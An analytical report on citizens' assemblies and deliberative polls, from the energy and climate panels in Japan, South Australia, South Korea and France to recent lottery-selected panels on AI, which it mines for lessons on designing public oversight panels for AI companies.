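A deliberative poll can measure how briefings change opinions, but usually no decision depends on the results. Governments have also asked randomly chosen people to help settle technical disputes, while ministers, companies and campaigners tried to influence them. Four of the best-known cases concern energy and climate.

| | Japan, 2012 | South Australia, 2016 | South Korea, 2017 | France, 2019–20 |
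|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much nuclear power to use in 2030 | Whether to store other countries' nuclear waste | Whether to finish two reactors | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 to 2030, fairly |
| Members | 285 | 328 | 471 | 150 |
| Time | Two days | Six days over three weekends | A month of study at home, then three days | Seven sessions over nine months |
| Source of evidence | Briefing papers from a steering committee | Witnesses the jurors voted for | Each camp presented its own case | Experts, who also helped with drafting |
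| Result | More support for ending nuclear power | About 70% against in any circumstances | 59.5% for finishing | 149 proposals |
| Government response | Dropped after a change of government | Dropped the plan | Resumed construction | Adopted few proposals unchanged |

### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

In 2016 a royal commission found that South Australia could earn about $100 billion more than it spent by storing other countries' nuclear waste. Premier Jay Weatherill's government had the non-profit newDemocracy Foundation design two citizens' juries on the idea, and a local company, democracyCo, ran them. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement*, it wanted two juries because it thought that nobody reads royal commission reports and that most people expect officials to have already made up their minds.

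The organisers invited 25,000 people to the first jury, according to Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, and 52 served. These jurors picked out the parts of the commission's 318-page report that everyone in the state should discuss. The second jury had 328 members, including some of the original 52, and had to decide in what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue the idea. About 70% said the state should not pursue it in any circumstances.

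The jurors chose their own witnesses by a poor method. *Inside the 'chaos' and 'bias' of the citizens' jury* (Manning, 2016) gives the fullest account. Manning, a political scientist, appeared as a witness and wanted the state to keep investigating the proposal. Twelve organisations, of which he counts five against the proposal and "only a couple" in favour, had drawn up a list of 160 possible witnesses with short biographies. On the second day jurors added 40 more names without biographies. Each juror then got five stickers to put on a wall of 200 names, and some put all five on one name. The roughly 1,640 stickers averaged eight per name, but 16 jurors acting together could have given one witness 80.

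The vote selected no economist who could explain the commission's financial model. democracyCo tried to restore the balance by inviting Mike Young, who had chaired the committee advising on that model. By Manning's count, Young got 12 minutes, while economists who opposed the plan got more than 100. Heard (2016), in *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list*, adds that not every economist is competent in this kind of economics. Both critics disliked the verdict, but anyone can check the time given to each side against the programme.

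Some jurors thought the organisers were biased towards yes. In Equality by Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), one recalls that the harder the organisers pushed for a yes, the more suspicious the jury became. Carson, who was newDemocracy's research director, partly agrees. She writes in *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* that the government's publicity often promoted the proposal instead of asking open questions, so jurors arrived with little trust. Both complaints may be right, since the publicity could have favoured yes while the witness list favoured no.

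A faction of jurors also put red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no, and newDemocracy recorded about 30 comments from others who felt intimidated. The official advisory board reported concerns about pressure on the people who wrote a minority report, according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). Manning suspects that opponents of nuclear power were more willing to volunteer. Carson replies that about 5% of jurors held strong views, much as in the wider community. The organisers had no quota for attitudes to nuclear waste that would have corrected any skew.

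Carson and the board both blame the jury's size for some of the trouble. Carson would now start with seven local juries of 40 to 50 people and bring them together only at the end. The fourth day was the best. Jurors met in groups of seven to compare what they had learned, moved to new tables, and then each wrote a page on a single argument. The next session ran late and cut into the time for drafting.

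Carson says the final report contained evidence-based points that had not come up in the royal commission, a parliamentary inquiry or 40,000 online comments, but she gives no examples. In SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'*, a juror agrees that the question was too technical but thinks the verdict matched the community's feelings. If so, an opinion poll could have produced the same answer for less money.

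### Two national polls on nuclear power

Japan's government commissioned a deliberative poll on energy policy, held on August 4 and 5, 2012, less than a year and a half after the Fukushima disaster. According to Participedia, the government had published three energy options for 2030 on June 29 and wanted a strategy by the end of August. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) quotes James Fishkin calling it the first such poll that a government had commissioned before a national decision. Participants became better informed, and support for the option of no nuclear power rose, but they found no authority they could rely on to judge the key facts.

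South Korea used the same format in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his campaign to stop building two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but they were already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. According to Participedia, a nine-member committee surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 of them, balanced by gender, age and, unlike in South Australia, opinion on the issue.

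The committee also took more care over the evidence. Each camp wrote a chapter of the 70-page sourcebook, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the numerical claims, but nobody checked the other arguments. Participants watched 11 online lectures and then met for three days. At the end of each session, each camp had two minutes to answer a question, two to rebut the other side's answer and one to reply. Discussion was the weak point, because four one-hour sessions in groups of nine or ten gave each person only about 25 minutes to speak over the whole event, and the groups spent some of that time agreeing on questions for the experts.

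In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors, but 53.2% also wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a journalist who supported Moon's energy policy, calls this combination contradictory and blames the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money already spent. But the two views can be consistent. Suppose a reactor costs 100 to build and is worth 90, so it isn't worth starting. Once builders have spent 29 that they can't recover, finishing costs another 71 and still yields 90, so a sensible person could vote to finish it and to build no more.

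But the timing of the question mattered. An AI panel would face the same problem if a company asked it to approve a model after training, when most of the money had been spent and only the benefits of release remained. The panel could approve models it would have rejected beforehand, so it should set its conditions before training starts.

Participants mostly kept their original opinions. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, found that they tended to judge by their values, especially their political ideology, although they became more sympathetic to the other side. Discussion also barely changed opinions on the airport in the New Haven poll. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean and Japanese polls, which used the same method. Support for abolishing nuclear power grew in Japan, while a majority in Korea favoured completing reactors. The format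 evidently doesn't push people towards one side, but the countries differed in too many ways to conclude much more from the comparison.

The sharpest dispute was over who set the question. *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) argues that the president's office planned the exercise and limited it to two reactors when it could have asked about nuclear power as a whole. The government also refused extra seats for young people and residents near the plants, and allowed three months to avoid delaying its next electricity plan. The Korean interviewees the paper cites for these points belonged to environmental groups, which had lost the vote.

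Huang and colleagues view the choice of the committee more favourably. The organisers showed both camps a list of candidates, and each could name people to exclude. An AI panel could use this procedure to choose its technical staff, with the company and its critics each striking out names.

### How France's convention wrote its proposals

In April 2019, after the yellow vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, summarise its task as cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Pech co-chaired the committee that ran the convention. Recruiters phoned randomly generated numbers and chose 150 people using quotas that included age, education, occupation and region.

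Members had to write policies, a harder job than voting on an option that somebody else had prepared. They worked in stages:

1. The members split into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production.
2. Each group heard experts and drafted measures.
3. A support group of specialists answered questions and commented on the drafts.
4. A committee of lawyers turned the drafts into legal language.
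5. All the members voted on the results.

This division of labour lets people without legal or engineering training produce a text that a ministry can use, but it hides who contributed what. In the final vote, members adopted every proposal except a shorter working week. The margins were wide even on constitutional changes. Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* reports 85% support for adding a guarantee of climate action and biodiversity to Article 1. Such agreement could mean that the groups prepared well or that members deferred to one another and to the specialists. One sign of independence is that members did not propose a new carbon tax, which many economists favour, because the protests had begun over fuel taxes.

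Berghmans, Rüdinger and Saujot (2020), of the French policy institute IDDRI, concluded in *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat* that citizens can master the technical complexity of subjects like climate policy. They wrote within days of the convention's final vote. The quality of the proposals is weak evidence for their conclusion, because specialists helped write them. Questioning members individually about the measures they had voted for would have been a better test.

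### What governments did with the results

Macron had promised to submit the most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct regulation. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat interpreted this strictly, as a promise to pass on the proposals without rewording or adapting them. It added that success would also depend on parliament.

Estimates of how many proposals the government took up vary widely because people counted different things. In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, or 98%, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a change to the constitution's preamble, and a 4% levy on dividends above €10 million. The climate bill that followed in February 2021 drew on 46, or 31%. In March 2021 Reporterre, an environmental news site, estimated that the government had taken up about 10% unchanged, altered 37% and rejected 53%. Its figures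 put uptake at 10% or 47%, depending on whether altered proposals count.

The alterations were sometimes large. The members wanted a crime of ecocide, but parliament created a lesser offence with that name. The change to Article 1 never reached a referendum because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. Members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Legislators examining the bill heard from some members (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de membres de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat*, 2021), but the members had no power over amendments.

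In May 2021, the French member of parliament Paula Forteza asked the environment minister a citizen's question about the promise to take up the citizens' climate convention's proposals "without filter". The official record, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (Forteza, 2021), shows that she renewed the question in January 2022 and that it lapsed that June when her term ended. An AI company or regulator that promised only to "consider" a panel's advice could let it lapse just as easily. A duty to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons, would at least leave a record that everyone could count in the same way.

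Moon had made a clearer promise, to accept the Korean result unconditionally, and he announced within days that construction would resume. He also published a plan to reduce the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. Unlike the decision on the two reactors, that half of the outcome needed the agreement of every later government, and it did not outlast Moon's. World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026) reports that the state nuclear company has chosen a site for two more large reactors and another for a small one. In October 2026 the government set up a new deliberation on building reactors and will consult the result for its next electricity plan, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘원전 건설’ 시민 인식 변화 듣는다...제12차 전기본 공론화위 출범* (2026).

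In Japan, a conservative coalition took office a few months after the poll and abandoned the result. In South Korea, the authorities on the island of Jeju rejected a panel's conclusion about an international hospital. South Australia's government eventually did what its jury had recommended. In Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2017), a Greens member says that the opposition leader came out against the plan shortly after the verdict and that Premier Weatherill responded by calling for a referendum. In June 2017 Weatherill declared the plan dead, saying that it could not work without support from both main parties, according to InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this*. The jury may have changed the opposition's mind or merely given it a good moment to announce a decision it had already made.

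The prospect of being heard also seems to affect members' work. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and found that participation was more effective when the outcome seemed likely to be accepted. The OECD likewise names officials' commitment as a key reason for high response rates. Shin and Lee's comparison covers only two cases, however, and a government may promise more when it already expects an acceptable result, and Moon could have accepted either one.

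### What the cases can and cannot establish

These cases show that lay people can produce usable recommendations on technical subjects. The Korean panel gave its government an instruction that officials could carry out at once, and the French one produced texts specific enough for parliament to amend.

These cases can't show that civil servants, experts or an ordinary opinion poll would have done worse. Before the Korean event, Fishkin, in *Why deliberative polling?*, recommended interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the final weekend. Even that would not have shown whether the participants' new opinions were better. South Australia offers the closest comparison, because a royal commission and a jury studied the same proposal and disagreed. But the waste store was never built, so the $100 billion estimate can't be checked.

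The written record is also selective, because the people who ran or designed an assembly often write the most detailed accounts of it, as Carson and Pech did. In Participedia's article on the Korean panel, 12 of the 26 references are to the organising committee's report. Organisers see more than anyone else, and Carson is frank about mistakes, but organisers have a reason to present even a bad experience as a useful lesson.

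Journalists and academics are drawn to conflict. South Australia's second jury led to a long public dispute, and most accounts mention the first, which the advisory board called a success, only as background. A local panel that its council ignored may leave nothing but a report on a website that has since closed. The published cases therefore exaggerate how much conflict assemblies cause, and probably also how much influence they have, since reporters have little to write about when a government quietly ignores a panel.

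### How closely these questions resemble AI oversight

None of the four bodies worked as fast as a model release would require. Japan's was the quickest, with 36 days between the publication of the options and the poll, and researchers complained that this left too little time to prepare. Almost all the processes in the OECD's collection needed at least five weeks of preparation before the first meeting, and nearly half needed 12 or more. A standing panel would save most of that time because it would already have its members, staff and rules. It would still need time to deliberate, and Carson recommends six meeting days about three weeks apart, or about 15 weeks in total. That would suit a yearly framework review but would be too slow for a release decision.

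All four also worked mostly in the open. The Korean committee published its minutes and television channels broadcast debates between academics, while South Australian jurors could look through the market researchers' data and swapped campaign literature on an online forum. No member had to keep a trade secret for two years, so the cases don't show whether lay people would. American grand jurors, who are bound to secrecy, are better evidence.

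The nuclear science was more settled than the science of AI safety. Reactors have decades of operating records, and much of the argument was about costs, jobs and who should bear the danger. The South Australian financial model is the closest match to an AI developer's safety case. It was a long chain of assumptions that few outsiders could check, and Manning writes that even the commission wanted to test it further. Jurors heard mostly from the model's critics, while an AI panel would probably have the opposite problem and hear mostly from the company.

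Other formats give members more help in choosing whom to hear. In the consensus conferences that Denmark developed in the 1980s, a panel of perhaps 10 to 25 lay people spends its preparatory weekends writing questions, then selects experts who can answer them. This would have suited South Australia better than a long list of names, because the jurors would have known which questions they needed witnesses to answer.

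According to The Dissolve's article, such conferences usually deal with new technologies, like cloning or transplants from animals, that few people understand or have a stake in. Nuclear power in Korea, by contrast, involved powerful companies and a public that had heard about it since school. AI oversight is difficult in both ways, because most people have no settled views on how evaluators should test models and the companies have plenty of money to spend on briefings. In Korea the nuclear industry had more money, friendly experts and preparation than its opponents, even though the rules gave both sides equal time. An AI panel should therefore fund the case against the company as well as give it time.

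The question of how much risk to accept from AI resembles the Korean question about the long-term use of nuclear power, where members weighed safety against a stable energy supply and the environment. Reviewing an AI safety report is more like the work of South Australia's first jury, whose 52 members read a long technical document and identified the issues other people needed to discuss. They did this well in two weekends, but nobody asked them to judge whether the document was correct.

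## Case reports: lottery-selected panels on AI

Since 2023 organisers have also put questions about AI and related technology to panels of ordinary people. The table lists six of these panels, newest first. Five selected their members by lottery. The sixth probably did too, because the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, calls it a citizens' assembly, which usually implies a lottery.

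| Panel | Recruitment | Members | Time | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | 15,000 letters, plus 250 delivered by hand | 40 recruited, 29 finished | About 40 hours over three weekends | How the county government should use AI |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Alongside a survey of 734 residents | 40 | November 2025 | How to regulate and support the use of AI |
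| Belgium, 2024 | 16,200 letters | 60 recruited, 57 finished | Three weekends | What Europe should do about AI over five years |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 200,000 text messages | About 450 | One online event | How to deal with scams and false information online |
| Britain, 2023 | Lottery run by the Sortition Foundation | 11 | Four days | How to respond to the AI Safety Summit |
| European Union, 2023 | Random selection across the member states | About 150 | Three sessions of three days | How the EU should approach virtual worlds |

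### Snohomish County's assembly on AI in local government

In 2025 two public broadcasters in Washington state, Cascade PBS and KNKX, used public records requests to get thousands of pages of officials' ChatGPT logs. Officials in several cities had used the chatbot to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a Snohomish County Council member, read the broadcasters' reports and sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly in May and June 2026.

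The fullest account of the recruitment is Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Civic Genius drew addresses from the voter file and tax records, which would probably miss many tenants who aren't registered to vote, so it also hand-delivered about 250 letters to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a program called Panel then drew a representative sample from the people who replied.

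Forty people agreed to take part in the assembly, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished, though publicity such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still gives its size as 40. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 11 who dropped out, so it is unclear whether the remaining 29 still resembled the county. The organisers provided childcare and paid each member $500, or $12.50 an hour.

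KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the panel's work over three weekends. On the first, members heard from specialists in technology, law and government, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. These included licence plate cameras, Microsoft Copilot and Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask a caller. Several members were annoyed to learn how many decisions the county had already made without them.

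In the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack who gets through to an obtuse AI operator. Then they wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for comment. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Members could debate acceptable risk in this way without knowing how an auditor measures errors, although the right limit surely depends on whether the system translates leaflets or helps to dispatch ambulances.

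In the third weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Thirty-five of the more than 50 proposals passed. They included rules that a human must always make the final decision, that the county must tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and that residents must have legal recourse if their data leaks. The one unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

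A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace an entire department or class of jobs failed with 79% of the vote, just short of the 80% required. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour. If one more supporter had stayed to the end, the vote would have been 24 out of 30, exactly 80%, so dropout may have decided the outcome. The 80% rule also makes proposals easy to block. On a panel of 100, 21 members could prevent any criticism of an AI company from passing.

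The assembly also asked for a permanent "human oversight board" to classify each AI system by risk and plan the audits. The board would include independent technical experts, community members and county employees, who would be helping to oversee their own employer. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, told KNKX that the board mattered because new issues would come up after the assembly had finished.

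No county employee spoke to the assembly. A spokeswoman said the county executive had kept staff away to protect the independence of the process, but Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, and several members complained that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. An AI panel would be much worse off if it couldn't question the company's engineers, and it can hear from them and stay independent as long as somebody else chooses the other witnesses.

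Suppliers, by contrast, did get to speak, including the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, which helped produce Barrett and Greene's article. He praises the members' questions in that article. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* repeats his praise at length, so that account isn't independent confirmation. The questions he recalls were good. Members asked what happens to their data if another firm buys the supplier, and whether they would ever find out that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them.

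Some members of a county panel thought its remit too narrow. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental harm of data centres (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. An AI company would have more reason than a county to keep a panel's remit narrow, so members of an oversight panel should be able to add subjects.

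The published accounts include members' own descriptions of what they learned, but no test of it. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether and came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had wanted the county to get the most out of AI, began to think about fairness. It is mildly reassuring that they moved towards each other, because a one-sided briefing would have pushed both the same way. But reporters chose whom to quote, and two people out of 29 are weak evidence.

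The council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, but had not committed to adopting them. Assembly members presented their report on July 8, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, a councillor who supported the assembly, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed the report away.

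### Switzerland and Belgium

The EPFL AI Center organised its assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Its report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), combines the 40 members' 20 proposals with a survey of 734 residents. Few organisers let readers compare members' conclusions with the views of people who did not deliberate, as this survey does. The title of the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* summarises the members' message. The members used AI a great deal but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

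Belgium's panel, which the government convened while holding the presidency of the Council of the EU, is better documented. The organisers, Missions Publiques and two other firms, describe their methods in *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU* (2024). They took names from a commercial database of three million addresses, in a country of almost 12 million people, so many residents had no chance of an invitation. Because poorer people are less likely to volunteer, the organisers sent half the letters to people in less favourable socioeconomic situations. In all, 1,170 people (7.2%) accepted, a high rate for an invitation that offered only €320 for six days.

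The draw took account of language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and eligibility to vote, but not directly of education. As a result, 47% of the members had some form of higher education, against a target of 41%, and 17% had left school after the lower secondary level or earlier, against a target of 22%. The skew is much smaller than among the Austrian volunteers for the Good Council. The organisers also reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 24. They explained that this group could vote in European elections for the first time, and that people under 25 make up 28% of society although those under 16 have no vote.

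All 60 members came on the first day and only three dropped out later, a far better record than Snohomish County's. The organisers had phoned every member, held online information sessions before the first weekend and paid the €320 only at the end. They also offered hotel rooms, childcare and a contact point on WhatsApp. Nobody can tell which of these measures worked, but the phone calls and information sessions would be cheap to copy.

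The organisers kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, arguing that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". Members tried out 15 applications of AI, in fields such as health, defence and the media, then chose their own themes and questioned experts about them. They adopted nine key messages almost unanimously. One member abstained because he felt he had been unable to contribute much to the debate, although he agreed with its conclusions.

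The members filled in the same questionnaire before and after the panel. The scores below are averages out of five.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| People drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

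These figures do not prove the organisers' claim that panels transform their members, because the questionnaire measured attitudes, not knowledge, and there was no control group. Members may have trusted AI more because they understood it better, or because the panel began with an afternoon of demonstrations of its uses. For a panel that is supposed to be sceptical of AI companies, a 1.2-point rise in trust would be a reason to check who gave the demonstrations.

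Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the Belgian panel and the EU's panel on virtual worlds, take a much harsher view in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers created the appearance of public influence while steering members towards policies that officials and large technology companies already favoured. Their main evidence is that the panels' conclusions largely matched existing EU policy on investing in new technology and on partnerships with business.

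The Belgian panel gives this some support. A Microsoft employee sat on its seven-person oversight committee, and two more were among the guest speakers and experts consulted. The panel's members asked for more investment in European AI and looser rules on public spending for it. But they also asked for things technology companies would be unlikely to want, such as EU powers to check the data used to train models and to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke European rules. They also objected that the EU's AI Act treats deepfakes as a low risk. Petit and Oleart accept that a panel may agree with official policy for good reasons, so agreement alone can't prove manipulation. A better test would be to brief two panels differently and compare their conclusions.

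The organisers and the observers disagree even about a minor experiment, in which software transcribed the discussions and GPT-4 summarised them. Petit and Oleart call the transcription unsuccessful. The organisers report that recordings from laptops on the tables were often unusable, but that the building's microphones worked very well and the summaries mostly matched the facilitators' notes. Both accounts may be fair, but reading only one would give the wrong impression.

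Press Club Brussels' *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* notes that the panel members' concerns still differed somewhat from the contents of the AI Act. But the panel had little chance to change the law, because the EU had already adopted it when the members presented their report on May 25, 2024. An oversight panel would make the same mistake if it reported on a model after its release.

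### Taiwan, Britain and the European Union

Taiwan reached far more people in March 2024, and faster. Its digital ministry, then headed by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the volunteers discussed scams and deepfake advertisements online in groups of about ten. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. This is the most substantial result of any panel in the table, although scam advertisements were already a political problem and the legislature might have passed a law without the panel. Recruiting by text message suits an event of a few hours better than a two-year term, for which organisers would need to know much more about the volunteers.

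The People's Panel on AI met in Britain in November 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit on the risks of frontier AI. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay by the panel's organisers, describes a lottery balanced on age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI and several features of where people lived. Quotas were essential because the panel had only 11 members, and a plain lottery of that size has a 57% chance of leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population.

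The members watched the summit by livestream, tried out AI tools, attended fringe events and questioned experts who had been at the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists a global governing body for AI as their first recommendation. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which organised the panel, later wrote that its members had added depth to the summit's discussions. He was judging his own project, and the members were never in the room where ministers and company executives talked.

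The EU's panel on virtual worlds is only loosely about AI, but its organisers faced a similar difficulty, since few members would have known much about the subject. The European Commission recruited people at random from across the EU for three sessions between February and April 2023, and held the online session in a virtual world built for it. Missions Publiques ran this panel, France's climate convention and later the Belgian panel on AI. A few firms thus have most of the experience in this field. That helps with logistics, but a firm that hopes for the next government contract has little reason to let a panel embarrass the government. An AI oversight panel should hire its own facilitators for the same reason it should choose its own evaluator.

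### Consultations run by AI companies

Between 2022 and 2024, several AI companies experimented with asking the public for guidance. In an article proposing a global constitution for AI, Landemore urges the companies to resume these efforts.

Meta ran the largest panels. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold online discussions in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries considered harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 it held two more of what it called Community Forums, this time on generative AI. In each, more than 1,000 people from several countries discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. Stanford's method normally starts with a random sample, but Landemore does not describe how Meta found the participants. She wants Meta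 to turn what she calls "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" into a standing institution.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited the participants to resemble the adult population, so they were not chosen by lottery. They voted on one another's statements online without meeting. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. In some areas, its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

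Landemore regards this as evidence that public input can improve a model. It is some evidence, but it comes from a single comparison that Anthropic ran itself. Even so, a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do. That sample is about 80 times as large as the 2023 one, but it contains only people who already use the product and agreed to be interviewed.

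In 2023 OpenAI's grant competition, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would have allowed.

None of these exercises bound the company that paid for it, and each company could stop at any time. AI companies can clearly afford large samples, so money doesn't explain why the consultations remained pilots. A law or a contract, like the federal purchasing rule in Frazier's plan for an AI constitution council, would have to oblige them to continue.

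### How near these panels came to frontier AI

Britain's panel came nearest to frontier AI, because the summit it followed was about the most capable models. But its members responded to speeches and events and did not examine any model. Snohomish County's assembly considered products that may run on frontier models, such as Copilot, but asked how a county should use them, not whether the models were safe. The Belgian organisers deliberately excluded frontier AI. Anthropic's participants shaped a model's behaviour, which is different from judging whether a model is dangerous.

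There is no sign that any of the panels had access to confidential evidence. The documents that led to the Snohomish assembly were public records, and journalists sat in on its small-group discussions after promising not to name the speakers. This openness suited a debate about county services, but these cases, like the energy and climate panels, can't show whether lay people would keep a developer's secrets or whether a company would share anything useful with them.

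None of the panels had the job of meeting again to check what officials or companies had done. The nearest thing to a follow-up is an online event that New America, a think tank, announced for November 2, 2026, with Raithatha, the software engineer, speaking alongside Mead and Nehring, two councillors who had supported the assembly from the start. A public conversation of this kind is a poor substitute for an inspection. The Belgian members wanted a European working group to monitor how governments carry out the AI Act and to keep citizens informed, and the Snohomish members wanted their oversight board, but neither group could reconvene itself.

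### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give panels a recurring forum to contribute to. It focuses on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an intergovernmental meeting first held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Connected by Data and its allies had already recommended "institutional docking" in their 2024 options paper. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) suggests how this could work at the UN. A global civic assembly on AI would contribute to the agenda before each Dialogue and get slots on the main programme, and organisers would track how the public's input had affected the discussions.

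The submission also asks for three things that would matter for oversight:

- The Dialogue should name the questions that need wider public deliberation and invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027.
- People affected by AI should take part in any audit or monitoring of the commitments that governments make.
- Members of local panels should be able to question experts at the Dialogue by video link, much as the People's Panel questioned people who had attended the British summit.

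Monitoring commitments comes closest to the work of an oversight panel, but the submission does not specify who would do it, how often, or with what access to evidence. The commitments would be those made at the UN, which so far require much less of companies than US state laws do.

Davies offers the Global Citizens' Assembly as a model. It chose 100 people by lottery for a climate assembly linked to the COP30 conference in Brazil, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. Its founders had planned to turn to AI in early 2026, but in May the submission still described what such an assembly "could" do for AI. Another group, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, was planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries.

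Much of the campaign doesn't depend on lotteries. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which differ in how organisers recruit people. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. One of Davies's best examples of influence also came without a lottery. In 2025 teachers in England used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI with more than 1,000 students over six weeks, and according to Davies the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. Connected by Data worked on that project, but the ministry had commissioned advice and was about to revise its rules, so it was in a good position to use the answers.

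The campaign launched formally on July 7 at a roundtable in Geneva organised by Connected by Data and 11 other groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation (Connected by Data, 2026). *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and co-authors, takes a similar position. It asks leaders to create docking points, funders to pay for both local and global deliberation, and practitioners to share briefing materials.

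The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the themes on which the Dialogue's members converged, including unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation with groups outside government. This short account does not mention a citizens' track. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the campaign also hopes to link its work to the next AI summit, in Geneva the same year. Even if the campaign secures these links, a panel would be speaking to diplomats, who have no direct power over the release of a model.

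## Standing bodies staffed by lottery

Unlike the AI panels, a standing panel draws new members again and again, which lets groups too small for a permanent seat take turns.

### The mathematics of rotation

*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives an example in which two successive panels can represent a population proportionally when one panel cannot. The population has four separate groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of it. Each of a panel's four seats represents a quarter of the population, so the largest group gets two seats, the next gets one, and only one of the two small groups can have the last. If organisers draw two panels in a row, they can give that seat to one small group the first time and to the other the second time. Over the eight seats, the groups then have four, two, one and one, which is exactly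 their share.

Two plain lotteries for four seats each would leave out at least one of the two small groups about 59% of the time.

Kalaycı and Micha want a sequence of panels to meet three goals:

- **Each panel is representative.** On a panel of *k* seats, any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population has a seat, and a group *q* times as large has *q* seats.
- **The accumulated panels are representative.** The same rule applies to all the seats filled so far. In its strictest form, it must hold after every panel and not just after the last one.
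- **Everyone has the same chance of serving.** Each person's chance is the total number of seats divided by the population.

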